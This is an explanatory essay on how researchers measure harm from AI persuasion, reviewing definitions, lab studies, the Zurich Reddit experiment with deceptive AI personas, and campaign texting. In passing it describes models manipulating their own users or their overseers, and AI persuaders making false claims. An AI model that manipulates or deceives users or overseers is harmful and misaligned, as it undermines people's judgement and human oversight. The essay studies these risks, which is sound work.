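# What counts as evidence of AI persuasion harm when field experiments are off limits

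## What persuasion harm is and what would have to be measured

AI persuasion is influence by an AI system on what people believe or do. Today that system is mostly a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People encounter AI persuasion in shopping assistants, companion apps, political text messages and ordinary chatbot conversations. Much of it is harmless, and some is beneficial, as when a tutoring program persuades a student to practise for another half hour. But some could do serious damage, as when it is used for fraud or propaganda, or when a companion app encourages a user's delusion.

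It is hard to find out how much damage AI persuasion does. The most direct test would be to have an AI secretly persuade members of the public of something harmful and then measure the damage, but research ethics and the law rule this out. Researchers instead use indirect evidence from experiments on paid volunteers, computer simulations, historical events that happen to resemble experiments, and the reports companies publish after removing covert propaganda accounts. Each source covers part of the harm, and it is easier to see which part once the whole has been described.

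### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much of the vocabulary comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defined the main terms, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restated them to build a test. They define persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, which includes both an honest lecture and a con. The term excludes coercion, which works by threats, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

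Rational persuasion means offering someone relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if she still finds these convincing after examining them. Manipulation avoids or weakens that examination. Under the 2024 definition, a model's output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to worsen the person's decision-making in the process. Deception is manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief.

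Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to persuade customers to switch to a new fund. Showing them the fees and past returns of both funds is rational persuasion. Telling them that the offer closes tonight, when it doesn't, is deception. If the chatbot dwells on a customer's fear of being poor in old age until she stops comparing fees, it manipulates her, even if everything it says is true.

Real conversations are messier than that, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence while also shaming the client's body. Philosophers have not settled the definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts the main theories into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. One popular idea is that manipulation is hidden influence, but nagging and guilt trips are usually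 done openly. Intent is also hard to apply to AI, because the 2026 restatement has manipulators acting "deliberately" and nobody knows whether a language model does anything deliberately. The 2024 wording avoids this problem by referring only to what an output is likely to do.

In practice, most of the numbers in this field measure persuasion of any kind, rational or not. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, mostly about British policy. The models, which were instructed to argue with information, were more persuasive. The number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People also had almost no sense of when a partner was telling them something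 false. Persuading people with information has the form of rational persuasion, but someone who gives way to a large number of claims she cannot check, some of them wrong, is not obviously reasoning well.

### Harm in the method and harm in the result

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm comes from the manipulative method itself, which wrongs a person by overriding their judgement, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if persuasion succeeds, such as lost savings, a refused treatment or an assault. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm, while rational persuasion never does but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, excellent arguments may persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal when they have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

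Manipulation can have good outcomes. Changing the default answer on organ donor forms greatly raises registrations, largely because people don't bother to change it back. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats this as a case that many would call beneficial, though one could still object that it replaces deliberation. The same paper discusses a definition of harm under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Identifying outcome harm therefore always requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

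Process harm is much easier to look for than outcome harm because it leaves traces in a transcript. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency in their model's replies. How often these cues appeared was a poor guide to how often people changed their minds. Outcome harm requires a person to make a decision that causes damage, which experimenters may not inflict. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used changes in belief and small real choices, such as giving up part of a bonus payment, as proxies. Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act focuses more on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

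### Three routes to harm

The most familiar route to persuasion harm is misuse, in which a swindler, a campaign or a government uses a model to sway other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, concentrates on this route. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models moved political attitudes further than standard campaign advertisements did. But it ties the danger to particular conditions, such as foreign interference or the targeting of vulnerable people, because persuasion is a normal part of democracy. The harm from misuse depends heavily on whether the message reaches anyone.

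A model can also manipulate its own user, with no outsider involved. The user is already talking to the model, so reaching the target is no obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which products tuned to keep people engaged fostered dependence and reinforced harmful beliefs, and it warns that training models on human approval may accidentally reward manipulation. A model with aims of its own might likewise manipulate the people who are supposed to oversee it. In any of these cases, manipulating one person can be enough to cause grave harm.

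Finally, effects too small to injure any individual can add up to harm across a society, even if nobody intends it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that participants' moral judgements shifted after short conversations and that the shift was still there at a follow-up. The paper raises the concern that millions of people could drift towards the same machine-made views. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if rival campaigns all depend on the same few models, the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for gain leverage over the result.

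A test built for one of these routes may miss the others. In the evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues, one person interacts with one manipulating model. The evaluation does not cover using a model to write material for a propaganda campaign, and it gives only partial evidence about effects on whole societies.

### The chain from message to damage

Psychologists have long broken persuasion into stages. William McGuire counted twelve, starting with exposure to the message, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. The political scientist John Zaller used two, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied Zaller's stages to chatbots and objected that nearly all existing research began at acceptance. An account of harm has to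 continue past acceptance, and six stages cover it: production, exposure, acceptance, persistence, behaviour and aggregate damage.

Production means that a person or a model makes the message, and AI has made this cheap. Exposure means that a person meets the message and attends to it. This is still expensive, which is why Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of chatbot persuasion per voter persuaded as well as the effect per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how strongly they persuade each viewer. Acceptance means that the person changes their mind.

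Persistence is whether the change lasts until the person makes a decision it could affect. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. A change that fades within months has little effect on an election held after that, but it may strongly affect a purchase made on the day of the conversation.

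Behaviour is what people then do. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Aggregate damage is the number of harmful acts times the harm each one does. Written as a product:

*damage = people targeted × share exposed × share of those who change their minds × share of changes that last × share who act on them × damage per act*

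The harm from AI is this product minus the harm that would have happened without AI. If a chatbot conversation replaces a television advertisement that is equally persuasive, the difference is about zero, however persuasive the chatbot looks by itself.

Economists use a shorter version of the same arithmetic. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, defines the persuasion rate as the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already going to comply. The overall change in behaviour then equals the share of people exposed times the persuasion rate times the share not already going to comply. In one example, a mailing raises turnout by only one percentage point among the voters it targets. But if only 10 percent of them received it and 80 percent would have voted anyway,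 the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent.

In an invented case of harm, a covert group builds a chatbot that argues against a vaccine and sends invitations to 10 million adults. One in a hundred (100,000) talk to it. The conversation turns 12% of them (12,000) against the vaccine. A fifth of those (2,400) still hold that view when their appointment comes, and a quarter of these (600) stay away. If one in a hundred missed vaccinations leads to a serious illness, the campaign has caused six serious illnesses. If the group would otherwise have used human-written posts that kept 450 people away, using AI caused only 150 of the missed appointments.

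Suppose the chatbot becomes twice as persuasive, which would be a startling laboratory result, while better spam filters cut the share of people who ever talk to it to one in ten thousand. Missed appointments fall from 600 to 12. The doubling hardly matters because the factors are multiplied together, so one near zero keeps the total small even when another doubles.

The same calculation can also give the opposite result. Even without a covert group, harm could come from a popular chatbot that half of the 10 million already consult about vaccines. If a slight slant in its answers turns 2 in every 100 of those users against vaccination, then 5,000 people stay away, at the same rates of persistence and behaviour.

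The product is a simplification, and it can mislead when the same people do not pass through each link in order. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a version of the AI moved attitudes and how much it increased signatures. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. So behaviour can change with hardly any change in attitudes. People who choose to hear a message may also differ from those who don't, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) shows that in a mixed population the usual approximation of the persuasion rate can exceed 100 percent. Damage also need not grow in proportion to the number of people whose behaviour changes, since six hundred votes can decide a close race but not a landslide.

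### What an experiment can establish

Acceptance is the link researchers know most about, because they can randomise it. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers either to a persuasive conversation or to a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. With enough volunteers, the two groups will have much the same mix of ages, politics and moods, so a clear difference between their average opinions afterwards must come from the conversation. That difference is the treatment effect. Because it is an average, it can hide that some people moved a long way, some did not move and some moved in the opposite direction.

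Researchers usually state the effect of persuasion in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. In a study published in 1926, Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 voters a card reminding them to register and gave 2,700 others nothing. Registration was 42 percent with the card and 33 percent without it, a gap of 9 percentage points, or a relative increase of 27 percent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 13.4 percent, because that rate excludes the third of voters who would have registered anyway.

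The vaccine example needed a count of people. A gap of 19.7 points in petition signing is that kind of measure, equal to about 20 more signatures per hundred conversations. A gap of 12.9 points on a 100-point agreement scale is an average shift along the scale, and it does not mean that 13 people in a hundred changed sides.

Internal validity is how well a study shows that the treatment caused the difference it found. Randomisation secures most of it, but dropout can undermine it, for instance if people whom the AI annoyed leave before the final question. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, settings, messages, outcomes and times. A study can easily have high internal validity but low external validity. The policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted a median of 14 minutes, with participants who were earning about £12 an hour, and a well-run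 experiment of that kind gives little evidence about a message that most people would scroll past.

Other sources of evidence start from other links. A natural experiment uses a change that the researcher did not make. For example, economists have compared votes in American towns whose cable systems happened to add Fox News with votes in towns whose systems did not. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert attempt to sway a public, and takedown reports describe what such an operation produced before a company removed it. AI providers' own investigations have found little sign that people shared this material widely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Agent-based simulations replace the public with artificial individuals. *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (2014) sets how tolerant these individuals are of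 differing opinions and how strong the media is, then counts how often the media wins over more than half of the population.

| Kind of evidence | Links it observes | Links it assumes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lab persuasion study | Acceptance; sometimes persistence and low-cost behaviour | Exposure, because researchers pay people to attend; costly behaviour; aggregate damage |
| Agent-based simulation | None in the real world; it calculates an aggregate result | Exposure, acceptance and persistence, which the modeller sets or a language model imitates |
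| Natural experiment | Behaviour across a population, such as votes; sometimes exposure | That the change was as good as random; the acceptance and persistence behind the behaviour |
| Takedown report | Production; part of exposure, such as views and shares | Acceptance, persistence, behaviour and damage; any operation that nobody caught |

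## Why experiments on an unwitting public are ruled out

A field experiment is a randomised test on people in their ordinary lives, often without their knowledge. In principle, it could measure every step from a message to the harm it causes. A University of Zurich team ran the closest publicly known attempt on a Reddit forum in 2024 and 2025. It measured only whether people who had asked for counterarguments changed their minds, but it still led to a formal warning, legal demands and a decision not to publish.

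### The Zurich experiment

The forum was r/changemyview, which has almost 4 million members. Users post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards its author a publicly visible "delta" (∆). The researchers used deltas as their measure of success.

Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. From November 2024 to March 2025, software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments. For the third version, the researchers trained a model on old comments that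 had won deltas. The AI wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posing as an ordinary user posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes later. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

Many of the accounts posed as people who did not exist. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), a copy of the forum moderators' announcement to users about the experiment, lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the AI's personas. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the comments that Reddit later let the moderators release, and found that 42.9 percent claimed some personal, professional or social identity. Since a researcher had approved each comment, this was deception even under a definition that requires intent, and so it involved process harm.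 The instructions given to the profiling model also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The team started with 34 accounts. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reported for the Washington Post that 21 of them had been shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning they could still post but nobody else could see their posts. Sources differ on how many comments the accounts made. The moderators put the number at about 1,700, The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, and the released archive contains 1,532 comments.

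According to the draft, the personalised version won a delta on 18 percent of posts, the generic version on 17 percent and the version trained on old comments on 9 percent. Human comments won one about 3 percent of the time. The draft ranked the personalised version above 99 percent of the forum's active users and described this as approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI.

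The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment was over, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators said they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. They also said the university's ethics committee had approved values-based arguments, and that the team had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated, though he thought the researchers were well-meaning and right to worry about AI.

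The university changed its position on the study. Its ethics committee had warned beforehand that the study was exceptionally challenging, and its non-binding advice was that the team should justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university formally warned the principal investigator, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Days after the public disclosure, it said the researchers had decided not to publish and promised stricter reviews. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

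### What the result could have shown

The experiment randomised only the choice between the three versions of the AI, so the comparison between versions is the sound part of the draft. It suggests that personal data hardly helped. The 95 percent confidence intervals, which show the range of values reasonably compatible with the results, run from 13 to 25 percent with personal data and from 12 to 23 percent without it. But the experiment had no randomly chosen set of posts without an AI reply, so there is no way to tell how many of the people who gave the AI a delta might have given one to a human instead.

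The claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans is shakier. The human figure averages over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a line, while each AI comment was the best of 16. The AI accounts also replied to 1,061 posts, but the team discarded the more than half that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, those 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Counting every discarded post as a failure would cut the AI's overall success rate from about 15 percent to under 7 percent. That is still above the human figure of 3 percent, though the human figure might need the same correction.

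Even a perfect comparison would have measured only deltas, which are public acknowledgements, on a forum whose members value open-mindedness, that a reply shifted someone's view. A delta doesn't show how far the view moved, whether the change lasted a week, or what the person did about it. Because the researchers screened out harmful comments, the experiment also could not have measured how well an AI persuades people to harm themselves or others.

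The experiment did produce some evidence that a laboratory could not. According to the draft, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments, which is worrying. But most of the accounts lost their audience within two weeks, and a propaganda campaign would have to overcome the same obstacle.

### The barriers

Most of the anger was about the lack of consent. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but that informed consent is a cornerstone of ethical research because it underpins respect for persons. US federal research rules let an ethics board waive consent under certain conditions, one of which is that the study poses no more than minimal risk. A test of whether AI can talk the public into serious harm would be hard to design within that limit, because researchers would only have reason to run it if they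 thought the AI might succeed.

An earlier Facebook experiment had led to a similar dispute. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether their own writing would change. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. Facebook and Cornell researchers published the result in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, treating users' acceptance of the site's terms as informed consent. The paper caused a public outcry, and the journal printed an expression of concern. The effect was tiny, so it can hardly explain the anger.

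Consent would not remove the duty to avoid causing real harm, which is why Akbulut and colleagues relied on proxies. If volunteers agree to let a chatbot argue with them about vaccines, a researcher who expects some of them to skip a vaccination as a result still should not go ahead. Telling them the truth afterwards will not help someone who has already caught the disease. The volunteers' families may also be harmed without having agreed to anything.

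A further problem with elections is that a test large enough to detect an AI's influence may also be large enough to change the result. Suppose researchers secretly test an AI that campaigns for one candidate in a local race. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points in the vote, they need about 10,000 voters who receive the AI's messages and another 10,000 who don't. If the shift is real, the experiment gives the candidate about 200 extra votes. A much smaller test would be less likely to change the result but would probably miss the effect.

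Platform rules also forbid most covert tests. The forum banned undisclosed AI content, and one of its moderators told Retraction Watch that the personas broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI, which made one of the models, requires its customers to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system. Platform rules are not always a good guide to research ethics, since a company could use them to block studies of its own failings. Here, though, the forum's ban protected what members had come for, which was to argue with other people.

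The law varies by place and by method. Reddit's case rested partly on its user agreement. In the EU, privacy law gives extra protection to data about ethnicity and political opinions, both of which the Zurich team inferred. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation becomes more relevant the closer an experiment gets to the harm it is meant to measure. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant. A secret test of campaign texts would therefore be hard to run in those states.

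Finally, the treatment can spill over to people outside the treated group. Anyone could read the Zurich accounts' comments, and someone whom an AI persuades may then persuade a friend. If the friend is in the comparison group, the two groups become more alike and the experiment underestimates the effect. The friend has not consented to the experiment, even if the first person has.

Some damage spreads so widely that comparing people who received an AI reply with people who didn't cannot detect it. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members of r/changemyview would still trust that they were not debating bots. If trust falls equally in both groups, the difference between them is zero, although the whole forum is worse off.

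### The argument for secrecy

The Zurich team argued that it had no alternative. In its reply to the forum, which Ho quotes, it said that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors." This argument has some merit. People who know they are in a persuasion study may be on their guard, which would make an AI look less persuasive than it is. They may also change their answers to please the researcher, which would make it look more persuasive. It is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

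The moderators replied that a gap in the research does not entitle anyone to experiment on people who haven't consented. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. This is a weaker substitute for a field experiment than they suggested, because nobody can find out from an archive whether a new argument would have changed the original poster's mind.

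The subjects of the Zurich experiment had publicly asked strangers to change their minds, which the targets of a fraud or a propaganda campaign don't do, so secrecy did not make the experiment a realistic test of harmful persuasion. People can also consent to a study without knowing exactly what it is testing.

### What researchers can still do

Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the Zurich experiment unethical but do not want experiments to stop. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla in November 2026, shows that a test can come close to ordinary life even when people have signed up for it. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly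 assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The Yale and Columbia ethics boards deemed the study exempt.

The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers ordinarily vary. A single openly persuasive conversation with another group at the end moved attitudes by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on basic income, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero. Basic income never came up in conversation for four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group. The study shows that researchers can hide a test's purpose from people who know they are taking part. The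 method still has limits, because the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views.

Shorter studies mislead people about a detail and correct it afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, food supplements and charities in their experiments, so that nobody could lose savings or take a supplement. Participants believed that they were giving up real bonus money, then learned the truth from a video and a written explanation, followed by a compulsory quiz. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave its AI adviser a concealed incentive to steer people and revealed it at the end. The study used everyday scenarios and excluded topics such as self-harm. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) had humans and AIs try to sway people taking a quiz, then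 told participants which kind of persuader they had faced and gave them the correct answers to the factual questions.

All of this keeps the stakes in the experiments low. Akbulut and colleagues assume that mild harm in an experiment indicates larger harm outside it, but someone who will risk a one-dollar bonus on an AI's advice may be far more careful with a pension.

Another option is to persuade people of something harmless or good for them. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Researchers can make the AI in such trials as persuasive as possible and follow people for months, because success is welcome. But the results are hard to apply to harmful persuasion. A chatbot that debunks a conspiracy theory can use real evidence, while one that promotes the theory has to invent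 evidence or leave things out, and it may be better or worse at persuading people that way.

### Campaigns' own tests

Political campaigns regularly try to persuade an unwitting public without needing an ethics board's approval. A campaign can send a message to a random sample of voters, then compare their turnout or survey answers with those of voters who did not get it. These tests could supply much of the evidence that academics cannot collect, but campaigns seldom publish the results, since a useful finding would also help their opponents.

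A growing number of campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 used language models to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. They mostly wanted to learn what voters cared about, but sometimes tried to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI." A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the opening text and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, a company that sells such a system, worked with ten campaigns in 2025. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half of that when NPR reported.

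Most people ignore the texts. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another seller, told NPR that his firm had sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. He also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. That rate may be higher because campaigns text the same person several times or because he does not count every reply as a conversation. Between 10 and 20 percent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts.

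The best-documented case came before the midterms, in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The message the station saw identified its sender as a virtual assistant. Andrew Missey, a founder of Convos, says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people are more willing to talk when they know it is an AI. If so, disclosure may hinder persuasion less than the Zurich team assumed, but his evidence is anecdotal and he is selling the product.

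Taylor's easy win is no evidence that the texts worked. Even if one in five of the people who replied had switched to her, that would have been about 2,000 votes among 1.1 million people contacted. To measure the effect, Defend Our Courts would have had to withhold the texts from a random group of undecided voters and compare them with the rest. It gave Wisconsin Public Radio only the numbers of texts and replies. Santalucia told NPR that his clients avoid publicity, partly to protect their "secret sauce" and partly because they are unsure how the public will react.

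## Lab persuasion studies

Campaigns rarely publish their tests, so most public data on AI persuasion comes from lab persuasion studies. These are randomised tests, usually online, on recruited participants who gave consent. They can show quite reliably whether a conversation changed people's minds, as measured a few minutes later. A few now also measure what people did afterwards, and their results make the studies that measure only attitudes harder to interpret.

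### How a standard study runs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a design that most other studies share. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Recruits passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI, and gave their age and other details. Each then received a random political issue, such as mortgage rates or public sector strikes, from a pool that totalled 707 across three experiments.

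Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. The researchers then assigned them to groups at random. People in the treatment group exchanged text messages with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again, rated the conversation and read a debriefing. A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked some participants the questions again.

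Researchers adjust the estimated treatment effect for the answers participants gave before treatment. Opinions vary so much from person to person that a shift of a few points is hard to detect, and accounting for where each person started removes much of that variation. Studies still need a control group, because people who have just been thinking about an issue may change their answers without any persuasion. If the treated group's average rises from 50 to 62 while the control group's rises from 50 to 52, persuasion caused 10 of the 12 points.

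### What the control group sees

What the control group does affects the size of the measured effect. In their 2026 petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic such as fluoride or recycling. If chatting with a polite AI improves people's mood, it does so in both groups and the effect cancels out. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used an unrelated video instead. Neither control group hears an argument for the position being tested, so the measured effect includes whatever any competent argument would have achieved.

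In the benchmarking experiments, the size of the AI's effect depended on what it was compared with. In August 2025, the researchers asked Americans whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Compared with an unrelated video, a conversation with an AI arguing for the policy raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The AI's effect was therefore 20.3 points relative to no persuasion and 6.8 points relative to the advocate's video.

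Technical faults can also weaken comparisons with human persuaders. On the other issue, a $15 minimum wage, a fault made the human video appear as a blank page. The researchers moved those participants into the control group and instead used an estimate from an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues. Adjusting for differences between the two samples reduced that estimate from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the AI. The evidence that the AI outperformed campaign advertising is therefore solid on immigration but somewhat weaker on the minimum wage.

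Conversation can also be compared with a written message. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read 200 words of AI-written argument instead of chatting. Conversation was 2.9 points more persuasive than the text with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5. The text alone had roughly 70 percent of the conversation's effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their study was smaller, which makes a three-point difference easy to miss.

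### What makes a model more persuasive

The 2025 experiments mainly investigated what makes one model more persuasive than another. Larger models were more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with about 1.6 more points. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

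The researchers also tried their own post-training, using a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would be most persuasive. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for models whose weights anyone can download, but only 0.6 points for large commercial models. The method raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant added 0.4 points, in line with the Zurich experiment.

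The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Of eight strategies, telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points.

The newer GPT-4o was less accurate, however, when given the information instruction. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 percent were accurate. An AI with web search checked the claims, and its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told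 to use facts. Accuracy may have dropped because it is hard to make that many claims without getting some of them wrong.

The advantage of information may not hold for later models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested the same kind of instruction in November 2025. The instruction increased the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Averaged over this instruction and the comparison instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8.

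These averages are imprecise, though the order was the same on both issues. The order also depends on the instructions, because GPT-5 with a plain instruction did as well as Claude at its best. A ranking of models by persuasiveness therefore partly measures how well each model responds to a particular prompt. The models almost never refused, so refusals did not affect the ranking. In one conversation out of several thousand, Claude discussed both sides instead of arguing for one.

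### Voters during real elections

People's views of Donald Trump are harder to change than their views on college fees for immigrants, because most have a firm opinion of Trump and many have never thought hard about the fees. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied the harder case in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Trump or Kamala Harris. The AI was told to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Including similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, more than 5,800 people took part, as Argyle (2025) reports in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. Another 500 people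 in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* put the American effects at about two or three points on a 100-point scale. That is small compared with the effects in the policy experiments, but Lin and colleagues describe their effects on candidate preference as larger than those of typical video advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the AI was especially good at softening the views of opposing voters and that the trials in Canada and Poland gave similar results. The AI arguing for Trump made more false statements than the one arguing for Harris.

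In the British policy experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. In the longer follow-up to the contest between AI and expert humans, only about 15 percent of the effect remained after five to ten months. Most of the fading seems to happen in the first month, although these were different experiments with different models.

One referee of Lin and colleagues' paper noted that a two-point shift matters little if it moves a committed supporter from 100 to 98, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Another pointed out that Lin and colleagues had not measured actual behaviour, such as turnout or donations.

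### AI compared with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI persuasion directly with human persuasion, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. AI and humans were about equally persuasive, so the small difference doesn't mean that AI failed to persuade anyone.

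The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average covers an earlier generation of AI models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the twelve comparisons used a single written message. Two of the comparisons, both from Chen and colleagues, supplied almost half of the participants.

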